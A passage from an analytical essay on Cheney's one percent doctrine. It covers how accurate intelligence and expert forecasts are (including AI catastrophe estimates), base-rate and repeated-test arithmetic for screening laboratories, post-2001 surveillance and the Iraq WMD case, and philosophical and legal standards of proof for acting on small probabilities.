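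*The Value of an Analytic Imagination*, from the security consultancy The Soufan Group, makes a related complaint about Cheney's rule. It argues that the doctrine adds a fear with no basis in experience, and that officials who adopt it have no easy way to back down. An insurer that overestimates the number of car accidents will notice within a year, but an official who overestimates the chance of a nuclear plot may never find out, because the official would also expect no attack if the response had worked.

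### How accurate intelligence estimates are

The largest public test of security officials' judgement had discouraging results. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed more than 60,000 probability estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers. Of the statements they said had a "remote chance" of being true, 12 percent were true.

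This suggests that officials are too quick to dismiss unlikely possibilities, which would support Cheney. But Friedman also found a bias towards false alarms. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent, so the officials tended to believe whichever statement they were considering. If an agency asks its analysts only how likely a laboratory is to be making a pathogen, their answer will probably be too high. The agency should also ask how likely the laboratory is to be making a vaccine, or doing something else harmless that would produce the same signal.

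The survey measured quick intuitions, and many of its statements were true, whereas hardly any real laboratory is making a pandemic pathogen. Raising every one percent estimate to 12 or 32 percent would therefore be a mistake.

Analysts who take more time can do much better. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had written for policy-makers between 2005 and 2011. They found that 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. Unlike the officials in Friedman's survey, the analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts fit the outcomes better by moving them towards the extremes, including changing every 1 in 10 to zero.

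That correction would be dangerous for catastrophic threats, where the difference between zero and one percent can determine whether an inspection takes place. The Canadian unit's scale had no step between zero and 1 in 10, so its good record does not show that analysts can tell a 1 in 100 threat from a 1 in 1,000 threat. American results are mixed. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates, which found that the early judgements were quite overconfident and the later ones were better.

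Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organizations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. Doing so would take few resources, and feedback seems to help. In Friedman's survey, officials who spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants made noticeably better estimates than those who did not. If a law lets an agency use emergency powers based on its own estimates, the law could reasonably require the agency to record each estimate as a number and set a date by which someone will check it.

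People with excellent records can also be badly wrong about unlikely events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, collecting forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters. According to its later review of some of the forecasts, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given AI systems only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as they did, in July 2025, and the experts had given them 8.6 percent.

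One such surprise proves little, since about one in 43 events given a 2.3 percent chance should happen. But across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of just 9.7 percent. They made the opposite mistake about green technology, which progressed more slowly than they expected.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This is a general problem in judging people who estimate small probabilities, since someone who always predicts no catastrophe will have a nearly perfect record until one happens. Combining forecasts helped more than picking the best individuals, because the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's.

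### Expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Estimates of the danger from AI show how far apart experts can be when they have no past cases to count. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, lists several estimates of p(doom), an informal term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 percent, and Elon Musk at around 20 percent. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

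These people are estimating different outcomes over different periods. Some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticizes a statement by the head of alignment science at Anthropic that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10 percent. She argues that no data support such figures, and that a number makes a personal opinion sound like a measurement.

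The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this confusion by giving everyone the same definition. In May and June 2026, it asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

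| AI progress until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with a shared definition, groups of informed people disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 was about 2 percent, and the AI experts' was 12 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on existential risk, so officials can't settle the disagreement by relying on the forecasters who did best on short-term questions.

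Most of these estimates are above one percent. If a law allowed emergency action whenever there was a one percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, it would already allow such action and would probably continue to for decades. The estimates may still be good reasons for ordinary legislation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, and a parliament could debate that. But officials cannot use a probability for a whole technology over a century to decide which company or computer system to act against this week, and need evidence about the particular case.

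### When nearly every laboratory is harmless

Evidence about a particular case can also mislead, even when it comes from a very good test. How much a positive result means depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among the cases examined.

Suppose a government screens 100,000 laboratories, one of which is making a pandemic pathogen. The test is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not the laboratory is dangerous. It will almost certainly flag the dangerous laboratory, but it will also flag one percent of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. A laboratory that tests positive therefore has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being the dangerous one.

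The 99 percent figure is the chance that a dangerous laboratory tests positive, but many people would mistake it for the chance that a laboratory that tests positive is dangerous.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before any test, the odds that a given laboratory is dangerous are 1 to 99,999. Each positive result multiplies the odds by the ratio

(chance of a positive result if dangerous) / (chance of a positive result if harmless) = 99% / 1% = 99

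After one positive result the odds are 99 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,010. A second positive multiplies them by 99 again, to about 1 to 10, and a third brings them to nearly 10 to 1 in favor of danger. This works only if the tests are independent, meaning that a false result on one does not make a false result on another more likely.

| Positive results in a row | Chance that the laboratory is dangerous | Harmless laboratories flagged | Chance of having missed the dangerous one |
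|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 10 | 2% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.1 | 3% |

With the figures in the laboratory example, a regional lockdown requires a probability of 39.8 percent, which takes three positive results to reach. A seizure is better than an inspection at any probability above about 1 in 4,000, so a single positive result would justify seizing the laboratory. Officials who seized every laboratory with one positive result would raid about 1,000 innocent research groups for each guilty one they stopped.

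If a negative result on either test clears a laboratory, adding a second test reduces the number of harmless laboratories seized from 1,000 to 10, which avoids harm equal to about 99,000 deaths. It also raises the chance of missing the dangerous laboratory by about one percentage point, which adds about 8,900 deaths on average. The second test therefore has a net benefit equal to saving about 90,000 lives, before counting any harm from the testing itself.

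Requiring a third positive test before seizing a laboratory would be a mistake. It would spare about ten more innocent laboratories, a benefit equivalent to preventing about 1,000 deaths, but the higher chance of a miss would cause another 8,800 deaths on average. The evidence required should therefore depend on how much harm the response does. A government should require two positive tests before it seizes a laboratory and three before it locks down a region.

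### Tests that share a source of error

Real tests are rarely independent. Suppose the government's test detects a genetic sequence found in both the pathogen and a harmless vaccine strain. One laboratory in 200 works with the vaccine strain, and the test flags these laboratories every time. The other false positives are random, and the test is still right 99 percent of the time overall.

The first round still flags about 1,000 harmless laboratories, but the 500 of them that have the vaccine strain will test positive in every later round too. Repeating the test removes the random errors and leaves those 500, so the chance that a flagged laboratory is dangerous never gets much above 0.2 percent. If the tests were independent, it would reach 91 percent after the third round.

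Even a much smaller shared error spoils the result. If only one false positive in a hundred comes from the vaccine strain, ten harmless laboratories will keep testing positive. Three positive results then mean about a 9 percent chance of danger, which is far too low for a lockdown. The government needs a different kind of evidence, such as purchase records or a visit by someone who can recognize a vaccine project. An enemy who knows how a test works could also fool it every time, and repeating it would not reveal the deception.

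Intelligence agencies face this problem when several reports turn out to have the same source. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost a hundred reports based on Curveball's claims. An analyst who counted them as separate confirmations would have become nearly certain that the mobile laboratories existed, even though all the reports relied on one man's testimony.

In a false alarm on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD (the American and Canadian air defense command), the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on heightened alert, and fighter planes and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. But all the screens received their data from NORAD's computers, where a training program that simulated an attack had somehow entered the live system. Officers contacted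 the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and called off the alert within minutes.

The radar stations could settle the question because they did not depend on the faulty computer. Several screens showing the same attack were little better evidence than one. If the officers had followed Cheney's rule in full, they would have had to prepare for retaliation as soon as they thought the attack had a one percent chance of being real.

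### When there is no time for another test

Testing again can do more harm than good if the danger grows during the wait. In the example with independent tests, the second test was worth about 90,000 lives, assuming it took no time. If the dangerous laboratory might release its pathogen before the result arrives, the second test is worth the delay only when the chance of this is below about 10 percent. If the chance is higher, officials should seize all of the laboratories that failed the first test, including the thousand or so harmless ones.

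A test that takes an afternoon will nearly always meet this condition, but one that takes two months may not, especially if the people in the laboratory learn that they are under suspicion and speed up their work. The government partly controls how long the test takes, because it can train inspectors and agree on access to records in advance, so that a second check can be done within hours of a signal. An agency that has not prepared will more often have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long, and it may then claim that the emergency left it no choice.

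Officials should also have to show why waiting is dangerous in the particular case. They can say of any threat that tomorrow might be too late, and if they never have to support that claim, the requirement for a second test will have no effect. They should have to estimate both how likely the threat is to be real and how likely the harm is to happen within the next day or week.

### Surveillance and tips after 2001

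American counter-terrorism after September 2001 provides figures on what happens when agencies follow up very weak signals. In October 2001 President Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain communications without court warrants and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. The agency passed leads to the FBI. Most were American telephone numbers that had been in contact with people the NSA linked to al-Qaeda.

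Inspectors general from five parts of the government later examined the program. They described two FBI studies of how many leads had made a significant contribution, which meant identifying a terrorist, deporting a suspected one or recruiting an informant. In a sample of leads from October 2001 to December 2005, 1.2 percent had done so. The other study covered every lead in a single category from August 2004 to January 2006 and found none that had.

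The rate of 1.2 percent is close to Cheney's figure and means that about 82 leads produced no significant result for every useful one. Whether that was reasonable depends on what agents did with the leads. In most cases they looked up the number in databases, identified the subscriber and sometimes interviewed that person. These steps are mild, and many could be worth taking on a one percent chance. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, defended the program on similar grounds, saying he would not dismiss it because of its percentage of hits. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said it had also helped establish that the country had fewer terrorist cells than officials had feared.

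The burden on subscribers went beyond interviews, because the FBI generally kept what it had learned about them, even when it found no link to terrorism. The 1.2 percent covers only the leads that reached the FBI, and the NSA had collected the records of many more people to produce them. Some agents doubted that the leads gave them enough grounds to open an investigation. The CIA did not systematically record how useful its share of the information was, so nobody could calculate a rate for that agency.

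The FBI also decided to follow up every terrorism-related lead from any source. In *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Threat and Suspicious Incident Tracking System*, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2008) found that the FBI had recorded about 108,000 possible threats, suspicious incidents and encounters with people on the terrorist watchlist between July 2004 and November 2007. The overwhelming majority had no connection with terrorism, but information in the system led the FBI to open more than 600 criminal and terrorism-related investigations between October 2006 and December 2007.

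In the 2006 fiscal year, the public sent the FBI about 219,000 tips, which led to just over 2,800 entries in the system, or about one for every 78 tips. Screening out the rest quickly was sensible, but the staff still could not handle all the remaining cases on time. Of the roughly 2,450 cases open when the auditors checked, 1,621 had been open for more than 30 days, the FBI's own guideline for routine cases. The New York office had about 700 cases more than 90 days old.

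The backlog shows that false alarms do harm that is easy to overlook, because every hour an agent spends on a harmless case is taken from a case that might be real. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General described a hypothetical call the system was meant to handle, in which a microbiologist reports that a colleague has boasted about planning to send anthrax to the state's governor. If such a call arrives among thousands of others, investigating everything protects people only if someone can tell which cases are urgent. The auditors found that the FBI handled high-priority cases promptly, so this part of the system seems to have worked. But supervisors had not recorded the required review in 12 percent of the cases tested, and the FBI had no measure of how well it was resolving threats overall.

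Mild responses to false alarms can also become harsher or last too long when nobody corrects them. Auditors suspected that the FBI had obtained grand jury subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence, without first opening an investigation. In a sample of 136 suspected cases, it had done so in 119. Government lawyers considered this legal. According to Courthouse News, a 2009 audit of the terrorist watchlist found that 35 percent of 68,669 entries rested on outdated information, and that the FBI had kept one person on the list for five years longer than it should have.

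### Iraq

The largest false alarm of the period was about Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative type of report, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, though some agencies dissented on the nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

The investigators who searched Iraq afterwards found no stockpiles, only old chemical shells from before 1991. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear program that year, although Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume weapons work one day. The Senate's intelligence committee later judged that most of the main conclusions in the 2002 estimate "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted by RAND).

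One of the mistakes had the same cause as the bias in Friedman's survey. Analysts learned that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes, asked whether the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and found reasons to think so. There was also evidence for the correct explanation, that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman suggests that the analysts might have avoided the error by weighing both explanations together.

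Iraq Body Count, a project that records reported killings, has documented about 200,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion of Iraq. About 4,500 American soldiers also died. Estimates that include deaths from the collapse of public services are higher and very uncertain. By the break-even formula, a war that kills 200,000 people is worth fighting on a one percent chance only if it would prevent 20 million deaths, which is probably far more than even a nuclear explosion in a large city would cause.

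People disagree about how much the one-percent doctrine influenced the decision. Waldron, in the London Review of Books, argued that the war's real purpose was to show what happens to a government that defies the United States in a region of strategic interest. In his view, some officials lied about being convinced that Iraq had the weapons because they thought the public would accept that argument more easily. Others sincerely thought Iraq might have them, and he guessed they would have put the chance at about one in three or one in five. If he was right, the doctrine could have justified the war to some of those involved without being the reason for it.

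The intelligence estimate suggests that the doctrine played a limited role in the decision to go to war. The estimate wrongly presented the chemical and biological weapons as a fact, so even a government that required a better-than-even chance that they existed could have trusted it and gone to war.

But the doctrine could have contributed less directly, by making officials less interested in checking. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before they left the following March. They found no stockpiles, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so a few months of negative results could not prove that it had no weapons. But the results did not depend on Curveball, and they should have lowered the estimated probability that it did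 have them.

### Warnings that officials missed

The opposite error, missing a real threat, has also led to many deaths. On 6 August 2001 President Bush received an intelligence briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". An FBI agent in Phoenix had recommended in July that the bureau look into extremists at American flight schools. In August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a student pilot whose behavior had alarmed his instructors. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters thought they had too little evidence to ask for a warrant. The CIA had learned in 2000 that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but the government did not put him and a companion on its watchlist until late August 2001, when both were already in the country.

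These warnings stand out now because everyone knows which ones were real. In the summer of 2001 they were mixed with many others that came to nothing, and none revealed the date or the targets. Nobody can be sure following them up would have stopped the attacks. But the steps officials failed to take were small, such as searching one laptop, sharing two names or telephoning some flight schools. A one percent chance of preventing a major attack would have been ample reason to take any of them. The case therefore supports the low-threshold claim but not the full-response claim.

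Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, gave the Japanese police more evidence. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its Tokyo buildings. They had used a harmless vaccine strain, so neighbors noticed only a bad smell, and nobody identified the anthrax until years later. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police at first suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was in a coma from the gas.

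By the end of that year, the police had found chemical traces of sarin in soil near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji. Sarin has no ordinary use, so this was strong evidence, and it came from a different source than the earlier complaints. The police moved cautiously, partly because the cult was a legally recognized religion, and planned large raids for 22 March 1995. The cult expected the raids and attacked the subway on 20 March. A rule that demanded more evidence for a search would have made this failure worse. Once the police had the soil samples, the threat was far more than one percent likely, and each further week of preparation gave the cult time to use its weapon.

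Agencies also miss threats because each one looks unlikely by itself. Suppose an agency is following fifty independent threats, each with a one percent chance of being real. The chance that all fifty are harmless is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or 60.5 percent, which leaves a 39.5 percent chance that at least one is real. An official who dismisses each of them as 99 percent likely to be nothing will be right nearly every time and may still let a catastrophe happen. The agency needs a response that it has the resources to make fifty times, even though the expected number of real threats is only 0.5.

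That calculation also assumes that the reports are independent. If all fifty come from a single informant who is either telling the truth about everything or inventing everything, the chance that at least one is real is still one percent. The agency should then focus on finding out whether the informant is honest, since that would settle all fifty cases.

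## Deciding what a small probability can never justify

In the calculations so far, a large enough benefit can outweigh harm to an innocent person. Many people think that some acts, such as torturing or killing someone, require strong proof against that person no matter how much is at stake. A law based on this view would set limits that apply regardless of the estimated danger.

### Torture on a one percent suspicion

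Waldron's torture argument, in the London Review of Books, combines Cheney's rule with the ticking-bomb case, in which waterboarding a prisoner is the only way to find a hidden nuclear bomb in time. Many opponents of torture make an exception for that case, so under Cheney's rule they would have to allow torture on a one percent chance that there is a bomb and that the prisoner knows where it is. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, notes that such a chance would be enough for "waterboarding or worse".

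Very weak evidence is enough to reach one percent here. Officials would arrive at that figure if they thought there was a 10 percent chance of a bomb and a 10 percent chance that, if there was one, this prisoner would know about it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Waldron objects to both. He argues that, outside television and law-school classrooms, nobody knows in advance that a bomb has been planted, that the suspect can find it and that there is time to reach it. He and others refuse to discuss ticking-bomb cases partly because permission to torture in an imaginary case of certainty can spread to real cases of suspicion. Gordon Ross, a reader, wrote to the magazine to ask whether anyone knew of a single case in which torture had stopped an attack in this way.

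The doctrine leads to equally bad conclusions even if we reject the ticking-bomb premise and start from less controversial ones. Most people accept that police may shoot a man who is certainly about to blow up a crowded train. Under Cheney's rule, they could also shoot a passenger with a one percent chance of carrying a bomb.

But rejecting the doctrine does not rule out the torture either. Suppose torture is as bad as 1,000 deaths, the bomb would kill 500,000 people, and torturing a prisoner who knows its location has a one in four chance of finding it in time. The break-even probability is then 0.8 percent, so ordinary cost-benefit arithmetic also permits torture at one percent. People who think this is wrong need a principle that keeps the standard of proof from falling as the threat grows.

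### Nozick on risk and rights

Rights seem to provide such a principle. If people have a right not to be tortured or killed, officials may not do these things merely because the total benefit is large. But officials rarely know whether they are about to violate a right, since the person they shoot may be a bomber or an innocent passenger.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought individual rights left room for only a minimal state, asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. One possible answer is that an action violates a person's rights if the expected harm to that person reaches a fixed amount. But the tradition Nozick was defending holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed amount could be no more than a penny. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million,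 a one in a billion chance of death is as bad as losing a penny, and the rule would forbid imposing that risk. Nozick found it hard to see how the tradition could draw the line anywhere else without being arbitrary.

In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith gives two examples which suggest that no single probability cutoff can separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A man who makes toast exposes his neighbor to a risk of dying in a fire, perhaps one in billions, and nobody thinks he needs permission. Another man has 100,000 revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping neighbor. If each revolver has six chambers, the risk is 1 in 600,000. Adding more revolvers could make it smaller than the risk from the toast, but the act would still be wrong, and anyone could rightly use force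 to stop it. Smith concludes that probability is only one way to measure risk, and that it also matters how abnormal it would be for the harm to occur.

Nozick's practical answer was to let people forbid some risky activities if they compensate those they restrict. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. To protect themselves, others may stop him from driving, but they must make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. If the extra safety is worth less to them than the compensation, they will not pay and he can keep driving. They owe no compensation to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on others.

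A compensation rule suits some emergency powers quite well. A government that closes a laboratory on a weak suspicion and finds nothing could pay the scientists for the lost months, and having to pay would discourage careless closures. Nozick's own version might not cover the scientists, because he limited compensation mainly to activities that nearly everyone engages in, such as driving, but a legislature could be more generous. The rule cannot justify torturing or killing on suspicion, since no payment makes up for a death. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that Nozick's larger defense of the minimal state fails at every step, though a government could adopt the compensation rule without the rest of his theory.

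Nozick also argued that probability alone cannot settle when a country may strike first. Suppose a neighboring country is growing stronger, and experts put the chance that it will attack within ten years at 5 percent. Most people would say this does not justify a war. Now suppose the neighbor has started the countdown on an experimental weapon that has a 5 percent chance of working. Striking first looks like self-defense in this case, although the probability is the same, because the neighbor has already made the wrongful decision to attack. In the first case it would still have to make that decision.

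Under this test, officials could act on a fairly low probability against a laboratory that may already be making a pathogen, but not against one whose staff might someday decide to. The test would also have ruled out Saddam Hussein's hope of resuming weapons work later as a reason for invading Iraq. Some threats will be harder to stop if officials must wait until someone has decided to carry them out. Nozick accepted this drawback, but it is serious if one scientist could make the decision and release a pathogen on the same afternoon.

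### Rights that hold up to a point

A moral theory is deontological if it holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. Absolutists, the strictest deontologists, think certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes the usual objection to absolutism, which uses a case where a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures one innocent person. Many people regard a theory that forbids the torture as absurd.

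Threshold deontology forbids violating rights for ordinary gains but permits it once enough lives are at stake. An official might be forbidden to torture an innocent person to save two people but allowed to do so to save a thousand. In one version the threshold is the same for every right, and in another it rises with the seriousness of the wrong.

Critics object that any such number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why the threshold should be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander pointed out that if 999 people are in danger and the threshold is 1,000, someone could push one more person into danger and so make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save them all. A sliding threshold also looks much like the cost-benefit calculation that deontologists wanted to avoid, except that it gives more weight to harm that the official causes.

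A legislature can accept some arbitrariness, since speed limits and voting ages are arbitrary within a range and still useful. Alexander's example is more worrying for emergency law, because officials just short of a threshold can reach it by raising their estimate of how many people the threat could kill, without pushing anyone into danger.

A threshold measured only in lives also doesn't deal with small probabilities. If torture is permissible to save 1,000 people for certain, it may seem equally permissible for a one percent chance of saving 100,000, or a one in a million chance of saving a billion. To rule this out, the law must set a minimum standard of proof that applies however many lives are at stake.

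Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why such a minimum is hard to defend. If a large enough benefit justifies a small risk of violating a duty, a larger benefit should apparently justify a larger risk. One solution is to cap the benefit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the value of saving lives approaches but never exceeds 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. An act with a probability p of killing an innocent person then has an expected loss of 1,000 × p, so saving lives cannot justify it if p is above 10 percent. Before using lethal force, officials would have to be at least 90 percent sure that the target was not innocent, even if all of humanity were at risk. The 10 percent limit depends on the chosen values. If killing an innocent person counted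 as −2,000, the limit would be 5 percent.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold without assigning specific values to outcomes. In his main example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Tarsney assumes that keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If the chance that the man promised is at least 50 percent, helping is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. He therefore has no reason to choose the game. Below 50 percent, this argument no longer rules the game out.

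This answers the objection that the threshold is arbitrary in simple cases, but a probability of one half is a poor threshold for emergency powers. It would not rule out shooting a man with a 45 percent chance of being innocent.

### When two permitted acts are forbidden together

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) describes a problem for any fixed limit on the risk of wronging someone. Two skiers are coming down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. Suppose it is right to kill a skier who is causing the avalanche deliberately but absolutely wrong to kill one who is causing it by accident, and nobody can tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

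Let the highest permitted risk of killing an innocent skier be 10 percent, and suppose each skier independently has a 6 percent chance of being innocent. Each shot is within the limit. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 11.6%

The limit therefore permits each shot and forbids the pair.

A defender of the limit could insist on judging each act separately. Jackson and Smith reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, by imagining a marksman who can kill both skiers with one bullet. That shot has an 11.6 percent risk and would be forbidden, though it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters. Capping the benefit does not help, because two shots have an expected cost of 120 on the scale above, while the value of all the lives saved cannot exceed 100.

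The same thing happens when officials use many emergency measures, each of which the law permits. Suppose the law requires a 90 percent standard of proof for detention, and officials detain fifty people who each have a 5 percent chance of being innocent. Every detention meets the standard, but on average 2.5 of the fifty will be innocent, and there is a 92 percent chance that the program wrongs at least one person.

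Measures against a single person combine differently. Suppose officials tap a suspect's phone, freeze his bank account, search his home and forbid him to travel, all on one suspicion that has a 5 percent chance of being mistaken. The chance of wronging him stays at 5 percent, since either all four measures are mistaken or none is. But the four together may be nearly as harsh as house arrest, so officials should need as much proof for them as for house arrest. Otherwise officials could avoid any strict standard by splitting a severe measure into mild ones.

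### Huemer's argument and the replies

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this problem affects every theory on which some reasons outweigh any amount of ordinary good. Such a theory can forbid any risk of a violation, which would rule out almost everything people do. It can forbid only acts that are certain to be violations, but then it will almost never apply. Or it can set a probability threshold and face cases like the skiers.

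His main example is criminal punishment, which matters more for emergency law than avalanches do. Suppose it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, and the highest permitted risk of punishing one is one percent. Suppose also that a country convicts defendants only when the chance that they are innocent is no more than 1 in 100,000, a thousand times below that limit. After a million convictions that just meet this standard, the country will have punished about ten innocent people, and the chance that it has punished none is less than 1 in 20,000. If the one percent limit applied to all the convictions together, the country could not have a criminal justice system.

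Raising the standard as cases accumulate would be unfair. Huemer describes a jury that could convict one defendant at 95 percent confidence but would need 99 percent for the next because of the risk it had already taken. The jury would treat two defendants with the same evidence against them differently because one was tried later.

David Enoch and two colleagues proposed applying the limit to each potential victim separately. Fifty detentions would then be acceptable because no one faces more than a 5 percent chance of wrongful detention. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who can end a war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. With a limit of 10 percent per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but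 may destroy the city, because each resident has only a 10 percent chance of dying.

An emergency law with only a per-person limit would push officials towards mass measures in the same way. It would forbid a raid with an 11 percent chance of killing an innocent guard but allow a lockdown that killed 20,000 people in a region of ten million, because each resident's risk would be 1 in 500.

Huemer would drop the absolute limits and give each right a large but finite weight. If killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 1,000 people die, a 6 percent chance of killing one is as bad as letting 60 die. The skiers no longer create a contradiction, because two shots count twice as much as one. But neither shot would be justified if there were only ten people to save on each slope, and any shot would be justified if there were enough. As in the ticking bomb case, a large enough threat would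 again justify torture on a one percent suspicion. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priorities instead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia explains that the paper's method involves ignoring very small probabilities. Ignoring them has some of the same problems as Buffon's floor.

Inconsistency between single acts and long series is the lesser problem for a legislature, because it can set one standard of proof for every detention, count the detentions, and review the whole program when the expected number of innocent detainees becomes too high. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a further test, under which a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair system that works to their advantage. Secret torture of a few suspects cannot meet this test, while courts and airport searches can, since the people who bear the risk of a mistake also benefit from the protection.

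### How courts have set the standard

American courts have sometimes let the size of a threat lower the required probability and sometimes set a standard that the size of the threat cannot lower. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson's leading opinion adopted a test from Learned Hand, the judge in the sunken barge case. Courts had to ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid it.

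This applies Hand's negligence formula to a revolution instead of a drifting barge, and a revolution is so grave that a small probability is enough to justify action. Vinson also argued that the government need not wait until "the putsch is about to be executed", which is close to Cheney's reason for not waiting for proof. In dissent, Justice William Douglas thought the party far too weak to be a danger in the United States and called its leaders "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas". The government went on to prosecute more than a hundred other party members.

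The court took a different approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of revenge against the government at a filmed rally. Since then, a state has been able to punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to cause it. A larger feared harm does not lower either requirement. Like Nozick's test for striking first, this rule protects people who have not yet done anything dangerous and might never do so. It covers only speech, so it does not protect a group that starts building a weapon.

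Standards of proof for police and criminal courts also mostly don't depend on the size of the threat. Judges usually refuse to define these standards as numbers, but the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff persuaded many federal judges to do so for a survey published in 1982. Their average answers were roughly as follows.

| Standard | What it permits | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop by the police | 30% |
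| Probable cause | An arrest or a search warrant | 45% |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% |

When Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, asked his colleagues in 1978 how probable guilt must be to meet the reasonable-doubt standard, their individual answers ranged from 76 to 95 percent. Even the lowest average in the table is about thirty times Cheney's one percent. The required proof rises with what the government wants to do to the suspect, but it is the same in a murder trial as in a shoplifting trial.

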